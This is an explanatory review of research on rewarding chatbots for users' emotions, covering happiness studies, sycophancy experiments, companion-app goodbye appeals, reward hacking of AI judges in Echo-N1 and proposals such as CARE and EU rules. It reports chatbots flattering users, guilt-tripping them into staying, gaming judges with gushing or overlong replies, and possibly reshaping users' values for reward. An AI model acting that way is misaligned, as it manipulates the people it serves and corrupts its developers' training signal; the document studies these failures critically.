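Hume's tests did not show how people felt after a conversation. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*. They had 334 Americans talk to GPT-4 and 193 others write journal entries on the same topics. After each conversation or entry, participants answered the question "How happy are you right now?" on a scale from 0 to 100. On nine of the twelve topics, those who chatted reported being happier than those who journaled.

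Each person in the chatbot group had three conversations of about five minutes on randomly chosen topics, which ranged from gratitude to guilt, depression and hurt feelings. GPT-4 had instructions to be empathetic and to put the person's emotional well-being first. Its advantage grew as the topics became sadder. Heffner and colleagues ranked the topics from 1 (gratitude, which left journal writers happiest) to 12 (hurt feelings, which left them least happy). After adjusting for age, gender, education and symptoms of depression, they estimated the chatbot's advantage in points as

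$$-2.09 + 1.69 \times \text{rank}$$

The difference between chatting and journaling is about zero for gratitude and 18 points for hurt feelings. On a scale where 50 is neutral, an average participant would score about 42 after journaling about hurt feelings and about 60 after chatting about them.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Heffner and colleagues recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, and the chatbot group was almost eight years older on average. They also excluded 48 of the chatbot group's 382 original members, some of whom hadn't finished all three conversations, perhaps because they disliked them. But the participants' first messages to the chatbot closely resembled the journal entries in length and tone, so the two groups probably approached the topics similarly.

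The timing is a more serious problem. Journal writers rated their happiness about a minute after recalling a painful event, and chatbot users about five minutes after. Some of the chatbot users' pain may have faded by itself in the extra time, which would also make the chatbot's advantage largest for the saddest topics. Participants rated their happiness only afterwards, so the 18 points are a difference between the groups, not a measured improvement in anyone's happiness.

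### Expressed and expected sentiment

Heffner and colleagues also examined which conversations left people happiest. A separate copy of GPT-4 scored the sentiment of each message that a participant wrote, from 0 to 10. The researchers then calculated the difference between the sentiment a person expressed and the sentiment they expected to express. They didn't ask about these expectations. For the first message, they assumed an expectation of 5, the neutral point, and for later messages they used the score of the first. If $s_1$ is the score of the first message, $s_m$ the average of the middle ones and $s_n$ the score of the last, happiness varied with

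$$2.20\,(s_1-5) + 0.55\,(s_m-s_1) + 0.97\,(s_n-s_1)$$

The last term is the change in emotion from a person's first message to their last, which CheerBots used as its reward with a simulated speaker. In this study, it helped predict how happy real people said they were. A model fitted only to the chats also predicted average happiness in the journaling group, with a correlation of 0.47. This is the best evidence that a reward based on emotion change can track momentary happiness.

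The evidence that expectations matter is weaker. Collecting the terms gives

$$0.68\,s_1 + 0.55\,s_m + 0.97\,s_n - 11$$

so the formula is equivalent to a weighted sum of how positive the messages were. It can't show whether people were happy because the conversation went better than expected or simply because it was pleasant. This makes little difference to training, since the user writes the first message before the chatbot has any influence.

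The precision of the predictions matters more. When Heffner and colleagues predicted people's happiness after conversations they had not used to fit their model, they were typically off by about 23 points, which is more than the chatbot's advantage on any topic. As with HappyBot's predictor, such errors matter most if they are systematic.

If users imitate the chatbot's tone, the sentiment of their messages could systematically misrepresent their mood. The chatbot was more positive than the participant in 90% of cases, and on sad topics participants gradually adopted its tone. A chatbot rewarded for positive sentiment in users' messages could raise its score by being constantly cheerful, because some users would start to write the same way. In this study, people who wrote more positively also tended to be happier, but nobody had trained the chatbot to make them write that way.

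A happiness rating also doesn't show why a person feels better. The prompt about guilt asked participants what they had done and whether they had forgiven themselves. Someone who left that conversation happier may have come to a fair view of an old mistake or accepted an excuse for it. Heffner and colleagues warn that steering people towards positive thoughts could distract them from deeper therapeutic work, and that short-term gains may not last. They still consider well-being a promising target for training, because developers could aim directly at what they care about instead of using proxies.

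### Being told you were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reported two experiments. The version published in *Science* under the same title (2026) added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants.

In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. A sycophantic version endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, and the other version disapproved. In the other two experiments, participants read a single reply after imagining themselves as the person in a dispute whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed people's answers, compared with the disapproving one,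 on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In the sycophantic condition, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% in the other condition. Yet in the live chats, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions.

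The chatbot's endorsement changed people's judgement. A friendlier tone made no significant difference to their belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends, and neither did telling them that the reply came from a human. So if training a chatbot to be warm harms its users' judgement, it probably does so by making the chatbot agree more often, as such training did in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues.

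The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results could therefore mean that agreement made people more certain, that criticism made them less certain, or both. The real disputes, unlike the imagined ones, had no outside verdict, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also looked at participants' intentions and letters, but not at whether anyone reconciled.

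They didn't measure mood either, so we can only infer that a mood reward would favour the sycophantic reply. That inference is fairly safe, since most people would rather hear that they were right, and admitting fault tends to bring guilt. Suppose a woman who has quarrelled with her sister starts with a valence of −0.4. A reply that takes her side raises it to +0.3, and one that asks how her sister might see things lowers it to −0.6. An emotion-change reward gives the first reply +0.7 and the second −0.2.

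If the woman apologised the next day and the sisters made up, she might be happier than the flattering reply made her, but the chatbot would already have lost its reward for the honest reply. Measuring her mood later could correct this, but it would still leave out her sister, whose feelings aren't in the formula.

Commercial chatbots already often take the user's side. Eleven models supported the poster in an average of 51% of cases when given 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues suspect that training for users' immediate satisfaction has contributed to this. OpenAI believed that such training had contributed to the same problem in the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

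### Staying after saying goodbye

People in the sycophancy experiments liked the chatbot that misled them, but a chatbot can also keep people talking without giving them any pleasure. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye.

GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and two people checked the chatbot's reply for emotional appeals. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained one, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellness, produced none, which lowers the share across all six to about 31%. Real users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, though the share exceeded half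 among some of the longest conversations. The appeals would therefore disproportionately reach the most involved users.

To test whether the appeals work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five appeals based on those in the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

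| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Negative reactions* | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | | 46 |
| Offers to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 4% | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 33% | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 11% | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 6% | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 21% | 70 |

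*Among a sample of people who wrote again after the appeal.

Every appeal kept people in the chat longer, and the most effective one kept them for about 80 extra seconds. Engagement was up to 14 times as high as after a neutral farewell, but that ratio is large partly because people who received a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing.

Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity explained the extra time and messages after the offer to say one more thing. Anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five appeals, but none of the extra time, which suggests that angry people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the offer to say one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while the enjoyment people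 expected from continuing stayed at about 57.

A reward for longer chats would favour all five appeals. An accurate reward for better mood probably wouldn't favour any of them:

- The grabbed arm, the pleading and the demand for an answer would lose reward by annoying people.
- "You're leaving already?" would probably lose a little, since it provoked some anger without making people expect to enjoy staying.
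- The offer to say one more thing would roughly break even, because it made people curious but no more inclined to enjoy the conversation.

On this evidence, rewarding mood is safer than rewarding engagement, as it was with BlenderBot. But a chatbot could still use an appeal to increase its reward. Offering to say one more thing gains it another turn, and if it uses that turn for a compliment that lifts the user's mood, an emotion-change reward will reinforce the combination.

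The other way depends on people being polite. More than half of those who answered the pleading appeal replied politely, and one participant reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". A program that scores sentiment from text would probably classify such replies as affectionate. But across all five appeals, about three quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave.

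De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the apps' appeals came from training, the developers' instructions or something else. The study therefore shows which behaviour each reward would encourage, but not that any reward produced that behaviour.

### Four weeks of conversation

Heffner and colleagues measured happiness right after a five-minute chat. In the sycophancy experiments, participants answered after one reply or eight rounds of conversation, and the farewell experiment followed people for at most ten minutes after they said goodbye. Loneliness and dependence take longer to develop. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or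 freely chosen topics.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain either change. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a comparison group that played word games instead. Over three weeks, it found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, though the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks.

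The engaging voice sounded happier and more empathetic than the neutral one, so it resembles what an emotion reward might produce. For the same amount of daily use, people who used it ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. This is evidence that an emotionally expressive chatbot doesn't necessarily harm its users.

If the engaging voice did harm by encouraging longer use, a comparison "for the same amount of use" would hide that harm. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, and those who used the chatbot more tended to end up lonelier and more dependent. This link is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to continue beyond the required five minutes, and people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk more. The trial also doesn't show how often people would have come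 back by themselves, because they were paid $100 to complete it, according to a companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. A developer who rewarded reduced loneliness would therefore favour different conversations from one who rewarded reduced dependence.

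Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a Llama model's internal activity, at five strengths, to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

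On a 100-point scale, people in the first session rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most popular, and the most strongly relationship-seeking ones put some people off. Over the month, people found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the others.

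Participants grew more attached to the chatbots even as the appeal faded. Their weekly ratings of how sad they felt when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Growing attachment isn't harmful in itself, and the excitement of a new friendship also fades as the friendship deepens. But participants felt less understood and connected over the same weeks, which Kirk and colleagues contrast with a healthy relationship.

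They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics. Over the month, people rated the emotional conversations about 4 points less helpful but relied more on the chatbot after them, for instance by acting on its advice or wanting to bring it their problems. The gap in reliance grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

These ratings measured how engaging the chatbot was rather than the user's mood, but they show the risk of measuring too early. A reward based on the first session would have overstated the lasting appeal of a relationship-seeking chatbot almost threefold. A reward based on the twentieth session would have been more accurate, but it would still have favoured that chatbot by 4 points, even though four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to people's emotional or social health.

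## Proposed corrections to emotion rewards

The KL penalty only slows a chatbot's drift towards flattery. Other proposals change the reward itself by subtracting points for echoing the user's emotion, having a separate model judge each reply, measuring how people fare weeks later, or removing emotion from the reward.

### A penalty for echoing the user's emotion

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, worry about chatbots that reflect a teenager's anxiety back and so make a passing fear seem justified. They argue that the adults who rate replies prefer comfort to a question about the evidence, and never learn whether the teenager was coping better six months later. Their "sycophancy penalty" subtracts points when the reply's emotion resembles the user's:

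$$R_{\text{stoic}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\ \text{sim}(E(x),E(y)) - \tau\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the user's message and $y$ the reply. $E$ is a sentiment model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and sim is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Jiao and colleagues suggest $\lambda = 0.1$ and a threshold of $\tau = 0.3$. There is no penalty below the threshold, so the chatbot gains nothing by becoming hostile to a friendly user.

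Suppose the list holds the probabilities that a text is negative, neutral or positive, and that these are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for the job-seeker's message. The table gives illustrative values for four replies.

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Similarity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're right, it's hopeless." | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| Reply A (help) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.058 |
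| Reply B (flattery) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Reply C (tips) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.001 |

The penalty lowers the score of the reply that echoes her despair. It doesn't affect the flattering reply, because that reply is cheerful and she is sad, but it takes points from Reply A for saying sorry. If a developer added this penalty to the emotion-change reward, Reply B's lead over Reply A would grow from 0.50 to 0.56.

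The formula works better when the user and the chatbot share a mood that should be questioned, such as fury at a colleague or excitement about stopping a medicine. But it would also penalize a chatbot for congratulating someone who passed an exam.

The suggested values are small as well. Similarity can't exceed 1, so the penalty can't exceed 0.07. The effect of a penalty that size depends on the scale of the helpfulness reward, which Jiao and colleagues don't specify. In the job-seeker example, flattery earned 0.83 more than the average of the other replies. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, the share of flattering replies would keep growing unless a penalty on flattery cancelled that whole gap, which is about twelve times the maximum penalty of 0.07.

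Jiao and colleagues have not trained a chatbot with the penalty, and they call the two values a "theoretical baseline". They plan to have experts rate 500 pairs of replies, then use simulated users, and finally work with adolescents. One of their proposed measures is the similarity between user and reply, calculated with the same function as the penalty. Training on the penalty would improve that measure almost automatically, whether or not any teenager coped better. The questionnaires on emotion regulation that they plan to give young people before and after would be more informative.

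A penalty for flattery has to cover what a reply claims as well as its tone. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) divides sycophancy into two failures: changing an answer because the user claims authority, and giving the same answer when the evidence is different. Its reward has a separate term for each. A developer could show the chatbot two versions of the job-seeker's application, one missing a required qualification, and ask about each with and without the remark "I've been a recruiter for twenty years, and it's perfect." The chatbot's verdict should depend only on the application.

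Replacing the remark with "I feel useless" would test for emotional sycophancy, although the paper itself uses only claims of authority as pressure. Its definition also requires the answers to be identical with and without pressure. That would rule out a gentler tone for a sad user, so the developer should compare only the verdicts. The method needs questions with evidence to support a verdict, and a quarrel between sisters seldom provides any.

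### Echo-N1: judges of empathy and human-likeness

*Echo-N1*, published in December 2025 by NatureSelect, the company behind *MICA*, bases the reward on two language models' judgments of each reply instead of on the user's reaction. One model, the empathy judge, infers what the user is like and needs at the moment, then compares the reply with a reference reply that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and rated 3 out of 5. The reply earns 1 point if the judge prefers it and 0 if not. The other judge awards a point if the reply seems more likely to come from a person than a machine.

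This reward gives no credit for a polite "thank you" from the user. But the empathy judge's instructions favour emotional resonance over guidance, and don't require it to check whether the reply is true. In one sample, a student is breaking down over memorising for an exam. The judge prefers a reply that claims to have a headache from just hearing about it and offers to find some music, over one that asks whether the student is still memorising. The first reply may well be kinder, but its claim is false, because chatbots don't get headaches.

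NatureSelect found that a policy could exploit a judge too. When it trained a chatbot against a general-purpose language model instructed to recognise human writing, the reward kept rising while the replies became stranger. One reply told the user, "you are the hero in my heart, you are the light in my eyes", and trailed off repeating the word "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled it human with a confidence of 95 out of 100, treating the broken-off ending as a sign of real feeling. A policy can therefore exploit a judge by gushing at the user, without complimenting the judge itself.

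NatureSelect collected such replies as hard examples and trained its own judges. The table shows how often each judge was right.

| Judge of human-likeness | Ordinary test | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge that sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge that sees the whole conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

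The judge with the best results here did badly in training. Because that judge never saw the conversation, the chatbot learned to write natural-sounding sentences that didn't follow from what the user had said. NatureSelect therefore used the judge that sees the conversation, even though it was wrong about more than two thirds of the hard examples.

Test accuracy was just as poor a guide to how the empathy reward would work in training. WorldPM, a model that outputs only a score, picked the better reply 98% of the time on NatureSelect's main test. The company's own judge, which reasons in words before choosing, scored 93.3%, though it had to be right with the two replies in either order. Yet a chatbot trained on WorldPM's scores soon wrote longer and longer replies until it hit the length limit. Making WorldPM compare each reply with a reference delayed this from about 3,000 training samples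 to about 4,000. With the reasoning judge, the reward grew steadily without this problem. But the judge's accuracy fell to 69% on replies from an unfamiliar model, and training may also make a chatbot's replies less familiar to the judge.

The finished chatbot passed 14 of 30 simulated support scenarios, while the model it started from passed none. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the scenarios, but it had also written the reference replies and many of the examples used to train the empathy judge, so the test was far from independent. The chatbot's score on a private test of memory and common sense in conversation fell from 45 to 35. The imitation stage before the reward training caused the drop, and the reward training recovered part of it.

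### Criteria that follow the conversation

*Echo-N1*'s judge applies the same principles from the first message to the last. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, let the criteria change instead. Before each reply, a model reads the conversation and divides a weight of 1 among three aims that match the needs in *MICA*: understanding, feelings and action. It also writes specific criteria for each aim. A judge then scores the candidate replies on every criterion, and the reward is

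$$r = \sum_{d} w_d\, \bar{s}_d$$

where $w_d$ is the weight of aim $d$ and $\bar{s}_d$ the reply's average score on the criteria for that aim. The method is called CARE.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weights after the job-seeker's first message are 0.3 for understanding, 0.6 for feelings and 0.1 for action. Reply A scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 on these aims, for a total reward of 0.65. Reply B scores 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, for a total of 0.55. If she later asks what she should change, the weights might become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The same scores would then give totals of 0.69 and 0.27, so flattery is rewarded less as the conversation turns practical. In the first turn, though, the result depends on the judge. If it gave Reply B full marks for feelings, Reply B's total would rise to 0.67, above Reply A's.

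Huang and colleagues trained the model that writes the criteria partly on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. On 166 new pairs, its criteria favoured the reply that people preferred 59.4% of the time and the other reply 29.1% of the time, with ties for the rest. An untrained model's criteria favoured the preferred reply 49.3% of the time. Even perfect agreement with people's preferences would not rule out sycophancy, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers more highly.

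The table compares CARE, applied to RLVER's training method, with RLVER itself and with Huang and colleagues' reproduction of MICA. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B. The last column shows how often 15 annotators with psychology-related backgrounds chose each system's reply as the best of the three, without knowing which system wrote it.

| | SAGE, judged by DeepSeek | SAGE, judged by GPT-5.5 | EMPA, judged by DeepSeek | EMPA, judged by GPT-5.5 | Chosen by people |
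|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVER | 46.5 | 65.0 | 26.1 | 19.2 | 24.6% |
| MICA | 79.0 | 82.5 | 52.1 | 25.4 | 23.9% |
| CARE | 91.4 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 38.4 | 51.5% |

People chose CARE's replies about twice as often as either rival's, which is better evidence than any of the scores. They chose MICA and RLVER about equally often, although the DeepSeek judge had scored them more than 30 points apart on SAGE. CARE's lead over MICA on EMPA was also 44 points with the DeepSeek judge but only 13 with GPT-5.5. A smaller DeepSeek model had scored the replies during CARE's training, so some of the larger lead may reflect scoring tendencies that the two DeepSeek models share. RLVER's score of 46.5 is far below the 79.2 that Tencent reported with DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user. Huang and colleagues may have tested a different version, but the drop could also mean that RLVER was fitted too closely to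 one simulator.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that an AI judge passes its blind spots on to the reward, and the policy can learn to exploit them. Updating the judge during training may not help, because the judge and the policy can develop the same blind spots. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that a reward that adapts to the user can make a chatbot more persuasive as well as more supportive. They recommend monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

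### Rewarding how people fare later

A judge rates a reply before anyone knows its later effects. Anderson and colleagues argued in August 2026 that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. By this they mean how well a conversation supports a person's life afterwards. That may require discomfort during the conversation, as hard physical training does. Users would choose between a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them.

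The proposals describe three kinds of training signal, in order of cost. The cheapest scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to take another person's perspective or offering sympathy without endorsing the user's account. In the quarrel between sisters, "That sounds painful. How would she describe it?" would score well even if it lowered the user's mood. Researchers would still have to show that these features improve people's lives, and a chatbot could learn to produce them mechanically.

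Training a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation takes more work. Its predictions could be used to reward each turn through potential-based shaping, but the developer would still have to decide which outcome to predict. Comparing whole conversations by what people report later, such as less regret or greater clarity, takes the most work.

Rewarding a chatbot for delayed outcomes slows its learning and makes causes hard to identify. Suppose that one version of a chatbot raises users' mood straight after a conversation by half a standard deviation, but changes their satisfaction with life a month later by a twentieth of a standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, a randomised trial would need about 64 people per version to detect the first effect and 6,400 to detect the second. That trial would compare two whole chatbots, and working out which reply made the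 difference would take far more data. People whom the chatbot has harmed may also be the least likely to answer the follow-up.

Following people's lives requires information about their jobs, relationships and health. Anderson and colleagues want companies to collect as little of this as possible, and only from volunteers. This protects privacy, but volunteers may differ from the users who most need protection.

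Someone also has to define well-being. Established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale offer a start, but good outcomes can conflict, as reducing loneliness and reducing dependence did in the four-week ChatGPT trial. Anderson and colleagues also want limits on harm to other people, which would mean considering the sister's interests. To avoid paternalism, they would have the chatbot briefly explain any disagreement and let the user overrule it. They accept that default settings and labels would still influence people.

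Leaving the definition to users' own values isn't neutral either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports 20 training runs that emphasised user values and 20 that suppressed them. On a scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), a neutral version scored 2.61. All 20 runs that suppressed values scored lower, and 19 of the 20 that emphasised them scored higher. The exception was the run that emphasised mentorship, which is encouraging for a coach mode. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single run, because the margins of error for 38 of the 40 runs overlapped with the neutral version's.

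Anderson and colleagues have not trained the mode they propose, so nobody knows yet whether these signals would work in practice.

### When the chatbot changes what the user wants

Later measurement assumes that the person who answers the follow-up judges by the same values as the person who began the conversation. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues examine what happens when a system can influence those values. The usual mathematical model of a decision problem has a single reward function, $R(s,a,s')$, for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. Their version, a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, has a family of functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for what the person currently values. The same action can then be good by one set of values and bad by another:

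$$R_\theta(s,a,s') \neq R_{\theta'}(s,a,s')$$

In a hypothetical example, the job-seeker talks to a chatbot ten times. At first she wants honesty, so an honest conversation is worth +1 to her and a flattering one −1. One flattering conversation is enough to change her taste, after which flattery is worth +2. A chatbot that is always honest scores 10. One that always flatters her loses 1 point in the first conversation and gains 18 in the other nine, for a total of 17. If training scores each conversation by what she values at the time, it favours the chatbot that changed her taste.

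Judging every conversation by her original values would fix this case, since flattery would then earn −10. But it would also penalise changes she might be glad of. Someone who at first wants only comfort may learn to value candid advice, and a chatbot judged by the original values would lose reward for giving it. The developer has to decide whether to use the person's original values or her changed ones, and measuring her mood can't settle that choice.

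Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods may systematically reward questionable influence, and offer their model as a first step towards methods that account for this. The problem could also affect CARE. The criteria for a reply are fixed before the policy writes it, so the reply can't influence them, but it can influence the criteria for the next reply. In the version of CARE that uses MICA's training method, a reply also gets credit for later rewards. A chatbot that is better at comforting than at analysing could therefore earn more reward by keeping the user upset, so that comfort stays at the top of the criteria. Huang and colleagues do not report seeing this.

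### Emotion as an input or an alarm

A developer could also let the chatbot detect emotions but keep them out of the reward. The chatbot might then use the wrong tone if it misread an emotion, but training would no longer reward it for cheering people up by whatever means worked. In Feng and colleagues' 2024 trial, EmoLLAMA, which had no reward training, left people in as good a mood as EmoLoop, which had an emotion reward. The two systems differed in other ways, but an emotion reward was not necessary for a pleasant booking.

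Giving a chatbot the user's emotion as an input is only as safe as the rest of the reward. A chatbot trained on approval could use readings of loneliness or fear to find the users who would reward harmful advice, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots did with their notes.

Jiao and colleagues propose switching the chatbot's style according to the user's emotion. A classifier would estimate the user's arousal, meaning how agitated they are, from 0 to 1. Below a threshold, the chatbot would talk with ordinary warmth. Above it, the chatbot would be instructed to drop emotional adjectives, support its statements with evidence and avoid unconditional validation. They would set the threshold low, accepting some false alarms to avoid missing anxious users. Like their penalty, the switch is untested. It would withdraw warmth from people when they are most upset, and Jiao and colleagues warn that the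 chatbot could respond insensitively to trauma or self-harm. They therefore want a safety rule that overrides the switch in a crisis, but the system would have to distinguish a crisis from milder distress, such as exam nerves.

Anderson and colleagues suggest a gentler alarm that watches for patterns over time, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress or lost sleep. The chatbot would slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different mode before suggesting outside help. A mild first response makes sense because most alarms would be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are in serious distress, and the alarm catches 80% of them but also goes off for 5% of the others. It would go off for 575 users, and only 80 of them, about one in seven, would be in serious distress.

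Dropping the emotion reward has a drawback, because a chatbot can learn things from users' reactions that nobody wrote into its instructions. Shi and Yu's bus system learned faster with a sentiment reward, and choosing BlenderBot's replies for predicted joy halved the share of controversial ones. Without such a signal, a developer might not learn that a chatbot is tactless until users complain.

Developers can still use emotion readings to check training. If users sound more distressed after an update, someone can read the conversations to find out why. The check stays useful only while nobody optimises for it. If a team retrained its chatbot until the readings showed less distress, the readings would have become a reward, and the chatbot might simply learn to steer people away from talking about whatever was distressing them.

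## What EU and Chinese rules mean for an emotion-trained chatbot

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot in the European Union and China. A program estimates how positive or negative each typed message is, and training rewards the chatbot when users' messages become more positive. The company later adds speech and a second program that scores the pitch, loudness and pauses in users' voices, but keeps the same reward formula. Adding speech brings several new duties in the EU, while the Chinese rules cover both versions because both offer emotional companionship.

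### Typed words and recorded voices in the EU

Article 3(39) of the EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about their bodies or physical behaviour. According to the law firm Freshfields, this includes facial expressions and keystroke patterns. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work covers a call centre that tracks its employees' anger by voice, but not inference from written text.

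The text companion is therefore not an emotion recognition system, however accurately it infers users' emotions from what they write. It would become one if the company also used their typing rhythm to infer how they felt. The voice version already is one, because it scores the sound of the user's voice. A company whose chatbot transcribed speech and scored only the words could make a good argument that the chatbot falls outside the definition.

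The definition depends on the type of data a detector uses, regardless of how much the detector can learn from it. Text can reveal emotions better than voice, as it did on scenes from *Friends*, so a text detector may be more accurate than a voice detector despite being less regulated. Training with a simulated user, as in RLVER, is even further from the definition because a simulated user has no biometric data. A company could use simulated emotions to train a chatbot to raise people's moods, release it without a detector, and have no emotion recognition to disclose.

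The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover using the voice companion at home. If an employer offered the companion to its staff, or a university offered it to students, the detector could become illegal. A robot tutor like Tega, which turned children's facial expressions into a reward, would probably be illegal in an EU school today.

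A medical purpose might exempt the employer's version from the ban. But *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* notes that exempt systems remain subject to data protection and employment law, and that medical-device rules may apply to emotion inference used in diagnosis or treatment.

Of all the Act's provisions, this ban limits emotion rewards most directly, because a company can't train a chatbot on emotion readings it isn't allowed to take. The AI Act still lets an employer train a chatbot on the mood of its staff's typed messages, but other laws may forbid it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system outside the Act's bans may still violate the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

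### What the company has to tell its users

Outside workplaces and education, the company may run the voice detector but must tell users about it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says this duty covers recordings analysed later as well as live speech. If the company scores last month's conversations to train the next version, it must notify the people in those recordings. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says they should be notified no later than their first exposure to the system.

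The notice doesn't have to give the purpose. A company could write "This app recognises emotions in your voice" without adding that it trains the chatbot to improve the score. Many users would probably assume that the detector only helps the chatbot choose a suitable tone. A user who knew about the reward would have more reason to doubt a compliment. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that a notice also can't legalise a banned use. An employer therefore couldn't avoid the workplace ban by informing its staff.

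### Which duties apply in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of the Act's duties and added new bans. It did not change the bans on manipulation and on emotion recognition at work and in education. The table shows how the main rules apply to the two versions.

| Rule | Text companion | Voice companion | Applies from |
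|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Yes | Yes | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | No | Yes, in those places | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious | Yes | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling users about emotion recognition | No | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on generated text and speech | Yes | Yes | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
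| High-risk duties because of emotion recognition | No | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

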